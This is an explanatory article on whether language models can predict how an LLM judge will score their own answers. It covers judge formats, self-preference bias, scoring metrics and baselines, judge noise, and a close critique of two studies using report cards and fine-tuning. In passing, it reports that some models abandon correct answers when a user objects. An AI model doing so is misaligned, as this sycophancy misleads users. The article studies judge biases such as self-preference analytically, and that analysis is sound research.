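# Can language models predict how an AI judge will score their own answers, and what does that show about self-preference?

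## LLM judges and the question of self-prediction

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of the grading of other language models, work that people used to do. An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to grade or compare these models' answers. A judge's score can decide a model's ranking and how its developers train it further, so some researchers have asked whether a model can make a self-prediction, which is a prediction of the score a judge will give the model's own answer.

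In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) asked a base model, "What type of rifle is an AK-47?" A base model has learned from large amounts of text but has had no further training as an assistant. The model answered that the AK-47 is a "bullpup" rifle, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. On a scale from 0 to 9, it rated its own answer 8 for both helpfulness and correctness. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gave the answer 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness.

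A gap like this could have several causes, and one pair of scores isn't enough to tell them apart. The AK-47 is not a bullpup rifle, and the model may have written 8 because it lacked that fact. It may also write 8 for almost anything. On another question in the same study, about a flashcard program that keeps shutting down, the base model gave its answer the same five scores, while the judge gave it 2 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness. The model may instead have applied a more lenient standard than the judge, or raised the score because the answer was its own. If the gap had been smaller, such as an 8 against a 6 for a short essay, the judge might equally have been the one in error.

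### What an LLM judge does

Most LLM judges are ordinary language models given a prompt that contains the question, the answer or answers, instructions on what to value, and a format for the verdict. Some developers train models specifically for judging, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists several. The verdict usually takes one of three forms.

The simplest form of judgment is a score for a single answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. Its prompt told OpenAI's GPT-4 to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. For example, GPT-4 might give a 7 to a travel post about Hawaii, one of the study's test tasks.

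A judge can also choose between two answers to the same question, or declare a tie. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, GPT-4 compares each model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Such comparisons can reveal small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and the order of the answers can sway the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in fewer than 24%.

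The remaining form is a checklist of criteria, often called a rubric. The strictest version uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply to a customer states the refund deadline. More often, the judge gives a mark for each criterion. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges mark sets of story elements from 1 to 7 for originality, dimensionality, coherence and tellability. The judge in the AK-47 case also used a rubric, with marks for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last two only describe the answer, so a higher mark on them is not a better one.

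The form of the verdict affects how hard it is to predict. To predict a mark for a single answer, a model needs some idea of its own answer and of the judge's standard. To predict a choice between two answers, it would also need to guess the other answer, and with a judge as sensitive to order as Claude-v1, it would need to know which answer comes first. The two main experiments on self-prediction both use marks. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict one of three grades before answering, while Zhang and colleagues collected the marks after the answer.

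### Why judges took over from human graders

Before chatbots, most benchmarks used questions with short answers that a program could check, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Zheng and colleagues argued that these tests didn't measure what users cared about. Users strongly preferred models with assistant training to the base models they were built from, but the two scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks. The differences showed up on open-ended questions, which had no reference answer. Older automatic measures that count overlapping words were little help in grading these responses, and human grading was slow and expensive.

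The team's solution was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 could score any new model's answers. LMSYS, the organisation behind MT-Bench, was already publishing these scores in June 2023. Its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) ranked models by MT-Bench score and by a rating based on 42,000 anonymous votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two unnamed models.

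Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human graders by comparing its verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. On the first part of each question, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts. These results did a lot to make the method respectable, but the average agreement partly reflects easy comparisons. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model that often failed to answer sensibly, and agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

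A judge that agrees with people can still make systematic errors. The same study padded 23 answers by rephrasing a list and inserting the rephrased items above the originals, which added length but no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. These models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe the judges of 2026, but researchers still study these kinds of error.

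Zheng and colleagues also examined whether LLM judges favour their own answers. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited, and the researchers wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether a bias existed. They thought a controlled test would be difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality too. Later work calls the suspected bias self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants, compared with how it scores others' answers. Researchers still dispute how much of it remains under proper controls.

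LLM judges are now also used to supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer is scored, and the training procedure makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. People can score only a limited number of answers. In the small training run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model wrote eight answers to each of 160 prompts in each of 15 rounds. GPT-5.4 therefore had as many as 19,200 answers to score under five headings, over six times the number of votes that the 58 graders produced in 2023. Training also passes the judge's faults on to the model, because it rewards whatever the judge prefers.

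### Correctness, quality and the judge's verdict

A researcher can ask a model three easily confused questions about an answer it has written: whether the answer is correct, how good it is, and how a particular judge will score it. The first is a question of fact and makes most sense where a known solution exists. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for this reason, earlier attempts to train models to predict their own scores kept mainly to mathematics, reasoning and programming. In answering the second question, the model acts as its own judge, and the score it gives is a self-rating. For an essay or a piece of advice, that score can be checked only against stand-ins for quality, such as human ratings, because there is no answer key. The third question is about the behaviour of a particular grader, usually an external judge, meaning a different model from the one that wrote the answer.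 The correct prediction is whatever score the judge goes on to give, even if the judge is mistaken.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two assistants were asked what a man pays for five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, acting as judge, calculated the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and declared the second assistant right.

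Suppose the model that answered $295 rechecks its sum and finds the error. If asked whether the answer is correct, it should say no, and its self-rating should be low. But an accurate self-prediction would still be that this judge will approve the answer and prefer it to the other one. Making that prediction requires foreseeing the judge's mistake, so a model that was excellent at arithmetic but knew nothing of the judge's weaknesses would get it wrong.

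When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same problem without the two answers, it arrived at $280. This conflicted with its judgment as a grader, apparently because the wrong answers it was shown had misled it. So even when the same model answers and judges, what it can work out about a question doesn't determine how it will grade an answer.

Experiments do not always distinguish between asking a model to rate its own answer and asking it to predict a judge's rating. Ashley and colleagues asked their models how an LLM judge would grade the response. Zhang and colleagues' prompt does not mention a judge. It tells the model to answer the user and then add a "self-evaluation block" with marks under the five headings, each defined in one line, and it includes some examples of the format. The researchers then compare those marks with those of the judge, GPT-5.4, and later train the model on the comparison.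 The 8 for the AK-47 answer was therefore literally a self-rating, though the study scores it as a self-prediction. This is a reasonable way to measure agreement, but it makes a mismatch harder to interpret, because a model that has no information about a judge can hardly have misread that judge in particular.

### What self-prediction would be good for

The practical motive is mostly cost. Ashley and colleagues have in mind small models that run on a phone or laptop, which handle many questions well but fail erratically on others. If such a model could predict a poor grade before it started writing, it could pass the question to a larger model and answer the rest itself. Asking a real judge each time would defeat the purpose, because the judge has to generate text, which costs far more than reading it, and the user has to wait for the verdict. The judge in their study was also worse at telling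 models apart when it saw one answer at a time, so careful grading would require several answers to every question.

Zhang and colleagues add uses for predictions made after an answer is written. Without calling the judge, a model could write several drafts and keep the one with the highest predicted score, or decline to answer when the predicted score is low.

These uses require different abilities. To pass on hard questions, a model must distinguish the questions it will answer well from those it will answer badly. To choose among drafts, it must detect differences between answers to the same question, so a model that gives every draft an 8 is useless even if the judge's average is close to 8. To replace judge calls altogether, its predicted scores must be close to the judge's. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others, and all three uses remain proposals. Ashley and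 colleagues leave a complete routing system to future work, and Zhang and colleagues do the same for decisions based on their model's marks.

Whether any of this could work depends on whether language models can predict how a judge will score their own answers better than a fixed guess would, which experiments can test directly. It is harder to tell whether their success or failure shows anything about self-preference. Measuring self-preference requires comparing how a judge scores its own answers with how it scores other models' answers of the same quality. A model that gives its own answer an 8 when an external judge gives it a 2 can look like it favors its own work, but that gap doesn't provide the needed comparison. In the AK-47 case, the base model scored only its own answer.

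## How a prediction of a judge's score is measured

Researchers score a self-prediction by comparing the mark the model predicted with the mark the judge gave. The same model can appear accurate or inaccurate depending on what information it had and how the researchers count its errors.

### What the model knows when it predicts

A model that predicts its score before answering can use only the question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can write a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next. A prediction made beforehand can at best match the typical result. A model that predicts after answering can read its finished answer and look for mistakes that a judge would mark down. This makes the task easier, but it also puts the model in much the same position as any other reader of the answer.

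Judges differ in severity, so it matters whether the model knows which judge will score its answers. Ashley and colleagues didn't tell their models. Their main judge was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and when they repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, the new judge graded more harshly. Zhang and colleagues, whose prompt doesn't mention a judge, had two more judges mark the same answers to WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. For helpfulness, correctness and coherence together, the base model's answers averaged about 4.2 out of 9 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 5.7 from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the same predictions can't be right for both judges.

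The rubric also matters, because the predicting models were not given it. Ashley and colleagues' judge used six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and formatting. An answer was graded "great" only if it reached the top level on all six, and "bad" if it was rated "bad" on any one. The predicting models had only the three grade words and an instruction to keep their answers to one to three sentences. A model could correctly predict that its answer would be accurate and still predict the wrong grade because stray formatting lowered the grade.

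Zhang and colleagues' model saw definitions of the headings, but the judge received more information. Its prompt added, for example, that missing facts should lower the mark for correctness, and the judge also received reference answers with human marks where these existed.

Finally, a judge can grade answers alone or side by side. Ashley and colleagues' judge graded all the models' answers to a question at once, so each grade depended partly on rival answers that the predicting model couldn't see. An adequate explanation might earn "great" among weak answers and "ok" next to a better one. The main results came from a panel that included extra, fine-tuned versions of some models. Removing these versions changed little, though a larger change to the panel could still matter. The two ways of grading can also conflict. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that a response with a lower separate score may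 beat a higher-scoring one in a direct comparison, so correctly predicting a separate score doesn't establish which answer the judge will prefer.

### The measures and what they miss

Suppose a judge gives five answers the scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. Predictor A predicts 5 every time. Predictor B predicts 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which puts the answers in the right order but is always two points too high. The table also shows the expected average results for a predictor that picks a digit at random.

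| Measure | A: always 5 | B: 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Random digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Signed error | 0 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Correlation | undefined, counted as 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average calibration score | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Exact-match accuracy is the share of predictions identical to the judge's grade. Ashley and colleagues used it, and it suits a scale with three grades better than one with ten. It ignores how far off a prediction is, so predicting "ok" for a "great" answer counts as no better than predicting "bad". In the example, B scores zero on this measure.

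Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the predicted and actual scores, regardless of direction. A's errors are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. This measure doesn't show whether a model's predictions are always too high or are wrong in both directions. Signed error keeps the direction by averaging the predicted score minus the actual score. A positive result means the predictions are too high on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. A's predictions are too high for the two weakest answers and too low for the two best, and its signed error is zero.

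Correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the judge's scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. B gets a 1 because correlation ignores the two-point offset. A's predictions never vary, so its correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, count such cases as zero. They tested whether models can predict how often they will behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, but their measures apply equally well to judges' scores.

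A's predictions are always within 2 points of the judge's scores, but only B's could be used to pick the best of several drafts. A few real scores from the judge would show that B's predictions are 2 points too high, and subtracting 2 from each would make them all correct, but shifting A's predictions by a fixed amount can't help in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues' main measure is the calibration score. For each answer, they average the error over the five headings and calculate (1 − error/9)², so a perfect prediction scores 1. If we treat each score in the example as a single mark, A gets 0.60, 0.79, 1, 0.79 and 0.60, an average of about 0.76, while B gets 0.60 every time. A therefore scores higher than B, even though A can't tell the answers apart.

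Averaging over the headings can also hide a large error under one of them. For the AK-47 answer, the base model predicted scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, and the judge gave 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The prediction for correctness was off by seven points, but the average error was only 3.4 and the calibration score was 0.39. Predicting 5 under every heading would have given a calibration score of 0.54.

Zhang and colleagues say they square the term to penalize large errors more, so that a model can't get most of the reward by predicting near the judge's average. The arithmetic doesn't quite fit that explanation, because each extra point of error reduces the reward by less as the error grows. Going from no error to one point reduces it by 0.21, while going from four points to five reduces it by 0.11. Squaring does discourage some hedging. If a judge is equally likely to give 2 or 8, a prediction of 5 gets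 a reward of 0.44, while a prediction of 2 gets 0.56 on average. Without the square, both would get 0.67. But as A shows, even with squaring, a constant guess can still do well when the judge's scores cluster in the middle.

The same study also uses a looser measure, which is how often the judge's score is among the five digits to which the model assigns the highest probability. Picking five of the ten digits at random would succeed half the time. In the example, a model whose five most likely digits were always 3 to 7 would succeed every time without distinguishing between answers.

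Any of these figures may also cover only some of the answers. Zhang and colleagues leave out responses in which the model failed to give its marks in the right format, so frequent formatting failures don't lower a model's reported score. Ashley and colleagues' charts show invalid predictions separately.

### What a prediction has to beat

In the example, random guessing gets an average calibration score of 0.53, and A gets 0.76 without any information about the individual answers. Beating random guessing is therefore a weak test, but both main studies rely on it. Ashley and colleagues mark the accuracy of a random guess on their charts, and Zhang and colleagues describe their base model as well above random. Neither study reports the result of a constant predictor.

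A constant predictor predicts the same score for every answer. On a scale with three grades, the most common grade must cover at least a third of the answers, so always predicting it can't do worse than random guessing and will usually do better. The advantage grows when a judge uses only part of its scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had several models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Scores from one of them, Qwen3-235B-A22B, clustered near 10, so always predicting 10 would have given a small average error. For a fair test, researchers should choose the constant using scores from other questions, because choosing it after seeing the test scores uses information that the model didn't have.

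A harder baseline to beat is always predicting the most common grade for that type of question. In Ashley and colleagues' study, "bad" was the most common grade for eight of the eleven models on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and "great" was the most common for eight of the eleven on LongFact, which asks for factual information. A model could therefore often predict the grade correctly by recognising the type of question, without knowing which model was answering.

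Even within one type, some questions are harder than others for nearly every model. To find out how much difficulty alone explains, researchers can predict a model's score on a question from the average score other models received on it. Blandfort and Pawar built a similar baseline for behaviour by averaging what the other models did, without asking the model under test. They then checked whether a model's prediction about itself added anything to that average. Without such a check, a high correlation across a mixed set of questions may show only that the model can tell easy questions from hard ones.

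The remaining baseline is another model making the same prediction from the same evidence. If that model predicts as accurately, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's study of behaviour, the prediction gives no evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks. The comparison needs some care, because a more capable model may predict better just by understanding the question better.

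Which of these baselines a prediction has to beat depends on its use. A small model that passes hard questions to a larger one only has to identify which questions are hard, so beating the best constant rule may be enough. Claims about self-knowledge require beating the stricter baselines as well.

Sample size limits all these comparisons. Ashley and colleagues' AIME 2024 test set had only eight questions, and random guessing among three grades would get at least four of the eight predictions right about 26% of the time.

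### The noise ceiling

Many judges give different scores when they grade the same answer again. Suppose a judge gives an answer 7 on four runs out of five and 6 on the other. The best possible prediction is 7, which will be right 80% of the time. This 80% is the noise ceiling, the accuracy a perfect predictor would reach given the judge's variation. The judge's agreement with itself is a different measure, and in this example it is lower, since two separate runs would match only 68% of the time.

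Noise in the scores also limits how high a correlation can be. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates this limit for human ratings as the square root of their reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than noise. If a judge's scores had a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect predictor would have an expected correlation of only 0.8. Averaging the judge's scores over several runs would raise the limit.

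Much of the noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score each of 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, although the judge's average scores ranked the responses about equally well at every setting. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Researchers can't always lower the temperature. The GPT-5 models in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which graded students' programming notebooks, required at least 1, and GPT-5 mini's total for a single student varied by as much as 6.5 points over five runs.

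Judges are most consistent when the task is narrow or the temperature is low. At temperature 0, the lowest agreement over five runs in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) was 95.5%. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, used GPT OSS 120B as a judge at temperature 0.7, and 86% to 90% of answers got the same score on all five runs. In a small check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge repeated its verdict in 71 of 82 cases (87%).

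Judges are less consistent on open-ended answers and finer scales. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched in 68.6% of cases, and the judge picked the same best version or versions every time for only 16 tables. This makes it harder for a model to choose among its drafts by predicting the judge, since the judge may not choose the same draft twice. These percentages come from different tasks, scales and numbers of runs, so they can't be used to rank judges.

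The closest evidence on the judge that Zhang and colleagues used comes from *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026). Three versions of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored conversations on one criterion at a time. Their agreement with themselves, corrected for chance and with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, while their agreement with human raters ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. Only self-agreement limits self-prediction, because a consistent mistake is still predictable. But the GPT models ran with reasoning turned off, and Zhang and colleagues' judge marked five headings at once, so the limit for that judge may be different.

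Stable average scores don't show that a judge scores individual answers consistently, which is what matters for self-prediction. In *ListQA*, each model's overall score varied by at most 0.0017 between runs, although more than a tenth of the answers did not get the same score every time. Ashley and colleagues argued that their judge was fairly stable because the mix of grades varied more between models than between subjects. That is indirect evidence at best, since a judge could keep the same mix while changing which answers get which grade. Neither main study reports having the judge grade the same answers again under the same conditions, so the highest match rate a model could achieve is unknown. Matching the judge 60% of the time would be poor if the highest possible rate were 95%, but close to perfect if it were 62%.

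### Confidence in correctness

Most earlier research on what models know about their own answers was about confidence, the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct. The paper usually cited is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models can estimate, to some extent, whether their answers are correct, and present their own findings as part of the same pattern.

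Researchers can check a predicted score of 7 as soon as the judge marks the answer, but they need many answers to check a confidence of 80%, because it is compatible with any one answer being right or wrong. A model is calibrated, in the usual sense, if about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Zhang and colleagues' calibration score uses neither probabilities nor frequencies, so a high score doesn't show that a model is calibrated in this sense.

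Stated confidence can have the same flaw as predictor A. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and reports 80% confidence every time has no calibration error, but its reports can't help anyone find the wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade students' science answers and report their confidence in each verdict. The average calibration error was 0.166, lower than the 0.229 they got when they used agreement among five runs as the measure of confidence. But on the second measure, stated confidence averaged only 0.57 to 0.64, depending on the dataset and the size of the models.

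Judges are often overconfident too. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of answers, one of them correct. GPT-4o, now an old model, picked the correct answer about half the time, with a calibration error of 39 percentage points. Qwen3-235B-A22B did best, with 77% accuracy and a calibration error of 12 points. Both studies measured a model's confidence in its verdict on someone else's answer.

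A model's prediction of its score is most similar to its confidence in its answer when the judge has an answer key. Ashley and colleagues gave their judge any reference answers included in the datasets, so a model that knew whether it would answer a medical exam question correctly would know most of what it needed to predict the grade.

Recent work supports a modest version of the older claim. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* asked Llama-3.1-8B how confident it was and compared its stated confidence with how uncertain it was among the answer options when it answered the question directly. The two matched better than chance before further training, and better still after it. But both measures come from the same model, so a match can't show whether the model would predict an external judge's score.

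## Predicting the score before answering

In the main experiment on prediction before answering, Ashley and colleagues asked eleven language models to predict the grade an LLM judge would give an answer the models hadn't written yet. The models range in size from Meta's MobileLLM, with 0.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, with about 120 billion. None is newer than 2025.

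The questions came from five datasets: AIME 2024 (competition math problems), LongFact (factual questions), MedQA (questions from medical board exams), MMLU-Pro (questions in 14 undergraduate subjects) and SciCode (scientific programming tasks). For each question, Llama 3.3 70B graded all the models' answers together, rating each one "great", "ok" or "bad".

### How the models made their predictions

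The model received a question and had to estimate the score a judge would give its answer. It was told to reply with one of the three grade words and not to attempt the question. If the software couldn't read the reply, the model received a follow-up prompt to give one of the three words. Some of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. They could start solving the problem in those steps despite the instruction, so their predictions may not come entirely before their answers.

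The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the model had only this prompt.

In the second, the prompt also contained a "report card" with a paragraph on each dataset. The AIME paragraph described the competition and then stated, for instance, that most of the model's answers had earned "bad" and that its ability to solve such problems was therefore "bad". For MMLU-Pro, the card added a grade for each of 13 subjects. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, most often earned "great" in biology and history and "bad" in physics and law. Every grade on a card was the model's most common one, which it may have earned on fewer than half of its answers.

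The model had to read the long card before every prediction, which added computation. For the third condition, the researchers therefore fine-tuned four small models, training them further on a narrow set of examples. They took the prompts from the first condition, replaced each model's prediction with the grade the judge had given, and trained the model to produce that word. The fine-tuned models then made their predictions without a card.

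### What the report cards and fine-tuning changed

Each cell in the table below shows the model's most common grade on that dataset, followed by the study's figure for how much accuracy changed from the first condition when the model had its report card. The DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen and Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason.

| Model | MedQA | LongFact | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | SciCode | Mean change |
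|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | bad, −0.10 | bad, +0.27 | bad, −0.15 | bad, −0.11 | bad, −0.43 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | bad, +0.28 | ok, +0.12 | bad, +0.91 | bad, +0.55 | bad, +0.90 | +0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | great, −0.01 | great, −0.12 | bad, +0.35 | bad, +0.24 | bad, −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | great, +0.22 | ok, −0.05 | bad, −0.22 | great, 0.00 | bad, +0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 14B | ok, +0.14 | great, +0.07 | great, −0.17 | great, +0.07 | great, −0.02 | +0.02 |
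| GPT OSS 20B | great, 0.00 | great, −0.13 | bad, +0.16 | great, −0.01 | great, −0.08 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | great, +0.03 | great, +0.09 | bad, +0.75 | great, +0.02 | ok, −0.13 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | great, +0.59 | great, +0.67 | great, −0.03 | great, +0.24 | ok, +0.38 | +0.37 |
| DeepSeek Llama 70B | great, +0.14 | great, +0.21 | bad, +0.53 | great, +0.10 | ok, −0.22 | +0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | great, +0.06 | great, +0.08 | great, +0.01 | great, +0.13 | great, +0.28 | +0.11 |
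| GPT OSS 120B | great, +0.04 | great, +0.18 | bad, +0.05 | great, −0.05 | great, +0.18 | +0.08 |

The abstract reports mean improvements of "up to 55% and 52%" from report cards and fine-tuning. Both figures come from one model, Llama 3.2 1B. The average gain from a report card across all eleven models was 0.13, the median was 0.08, and accuracy fell in 18 of the 55 combinations of model and dataset.

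Fine-tuning also helped some models much more than others:

| Fine-tuned model | MedQA | LongFact | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | SciCode | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | −0.09 | +0.19 | +0.23 | −0.07 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.46 | +0.19 | +0.66 | +0.64 | +0.65 | +0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.10 | +0.41 | +0.35 | +0.37 | −0.02 | +0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

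For these four models, fine-tuning did better than the report card in 15 of 20 cases and worse in four. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 3B on LongFact, where the report card lowered accuracy by 0.12 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.41.

The AIME results show that these changes are differences in accuracy, so +0.55 means 55 more correct predictions per hundred. The researchers used three quarters of each dataset for training and the rest for testing, which for AIME meant 22 problems and 8. They measured unaided accuracy on the training set and accuracy in the other two conditions on the test set. The gain of 0.91 for Llama 3.2 1B can therefore only mean that it was right on 2 of 22 problems without help and on all 8 with its card. Its gain of 0.66 from fine-tuning fits a rise from the same 2 of 22 to 6 of 8.

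Much of the headline gain therefore reflects how poorly Llama 3.2 1B predicted its grades at the start. A random guess is right a third of the time, but this model predicted its grade correctly on 9% of the AIME problems. On SciCode, its accuracy rose by 0.90, so it must have started at 10% at most. Since "bad" was its most common grade on both, it must usually have predicted a better grade or failed to give a valid reply.

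Ashley and colleagues write that larger models, especially reasoning models, predict well without help. The small changes for the two GPT OSS models are consistent with that, but they could also mean that the card didn't help. The claim doesn't hold for every reasoning model on AIME. By the same calculation, DeepSeek Qwen 32B went from 0 out of 22 to 6 out of 8, and DeepSeek Llama 70B went from 2 out of 22 to 5 out of 8.

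Using different questions before and after matters little for MedQA, whose test set alone has about 2,540 questions, but it matters a lot for AIME. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on AIME appears to have fallen by 0.22 with its card, from 13 out of 22 to 3 out of 8. But a model whose accuracy had stayed at 59% would get three or fewer out of eight right about one time in five. Running the first condition on the test questions too would have made the comparison cleaner.

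The card failed most often on SciCode, where it lowered accuracy for six of the eleven models. The researchers suspect that the judge wasn't capable enough to grade scientific code. This could explain the result if the judge's grades were erratic, but a judge that made the same mistakes every time would still be predictable.

### When the judge predicted its own grades

Llama 3.3 70B was both the judge and one of the eleven predictors, yet without its report card it mispredicted most of the scores it gave its own answers on MedQA and LongFact. The card raised its accuracy by 0.59 on MedQA and 0.67 on LongFact. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so without the card it was at most 0.41 on MedQA and 0.33 on LongFact.

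On LongFact, this is no better than random guessing or always predicting "great", the model's most common grade there. Unaided accuracy could be higher on the other datasets, up to 76% on MMLU-Pro, where the gain was 0.24, and up to 62% on SciCode, where the gain was 0.38.

The model was probably too pessimistic on LongFact. When it had a card that listed "great" for this dataset, its predictions were right at least 67% of the time. If it was following the card, at least two thirds of its answers earned "great", and it must often have predicted a lower grade for them without the card. LongFact asks for comprehensive answers, but the model was told to write only one to three sentences, so it may have expected to lose marks for leaving things out. When it graded, however, it compared its answer with others written under the same limit.

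Being the judge might not have helped Llama 3.3 70B predict scores because, as a predictor, it wasn't given the rubric or the finished answers, or told that it would be doing the grading. A model given the rubric and told that it would be the judge might do better. Llama is also the only model tested as both predictor and judge, because when the researchers tried GPT OSS 120B as the judge, they replaced it as a predictor with another small model.

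### Did the models just repeat their usual grade?

A report card lists one grade for each dataset, plus grades by subject for MMLU-Pro. A model can use it by working out which dataset a question resembles and repeating the grade listed there. It would then predict the same grade for every question in AIME or MedQA. Its predictions could become much more accurate even if it got no better at telling which questions it would answer well.

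The results for Llama 3.2 1B fit this explanation. Its accuracy rose by 0.28 to 0.91 on the four datasets where its card listed "bad", but by only 0.12 on LongFact, where the card listed "ok". The models' predictions also generally varied less than the judge's grades, which the researchers attributed to the models sorting questions into coarse categories. When the researchers shortened the card to one sentence per dataset, accuracy dropped noticeably. The short card kept each dataset's overall grade but left out the grades by subject and most of the description that would help a model match a question to the right entry.

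Repetition doesn't explain everything, because some models seem to have been unable even to repeat a grade. MobileLLM's most common grade was "bad" on every dataset and in every subject, so its card listed "bad" 23 times and no other grade. Copying that grade should have been easy, but the model's accuracy fell on four of the five datasets, which suggests that it ignored the card, misread it or gave invalid replies. Fine-tuning still left it less accurate than before on three datasets, even though "bad" was the most common correct reply in its training examples.

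Fine-tuning could teach a model more than its usual grade. The training examples paired individual questions with their grades, so a model could learn which kinds of question in a dataset it does badly on. But Ashley and colleagues note that fine-tuned predictions were much better for the smaller models, whose grades were more concentrated. The same pattern would appear if the models had mainly learned to repeat a common grade. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, so the researchers would have to check whether, within one dataset, answers predicted to be "great" earned better grades than answers predicted to be "bad".

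The difference matters on a phone that sends some questions to a larger model. If Llama 3.2 1B followed its card exactly, it would send the larger model every question that looked like those in AIME, MedQA, MMLU-Pro or SciCode. A developer could write that rule without asking the model to predict anything.

Both methods get their added information from the judge's past grades, which another system could also use. Predicting a score in advance doesn't require the model that will answer, either. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues studied scores from reward models, which are trained to score answers. They found it straightforward to predict a given model's expected score on a given prompt before seeing any of that model's answers. Accurate prediction before answering is therefore weak evidence of privileged access.

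### Changing the judge and the rubric

When Ashley and colleagues repeated the experiment with the harsher judge, GPT OSS 120B, the report cards still generally improved the predictions. The researchers considered this model a poor judge because it sometimes produced corrupted output and tended to give many answers the same grade. The repeated grades make the result less reassuring, since they are easy to predict by always guessing the most common one.

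They also had the original judge grade each answer separately. The published results show how those grades were distributed but not how well the models predicted them. These results therefore support the choice to grade answers together, but they don't show whether separate grades would be easier to predict.

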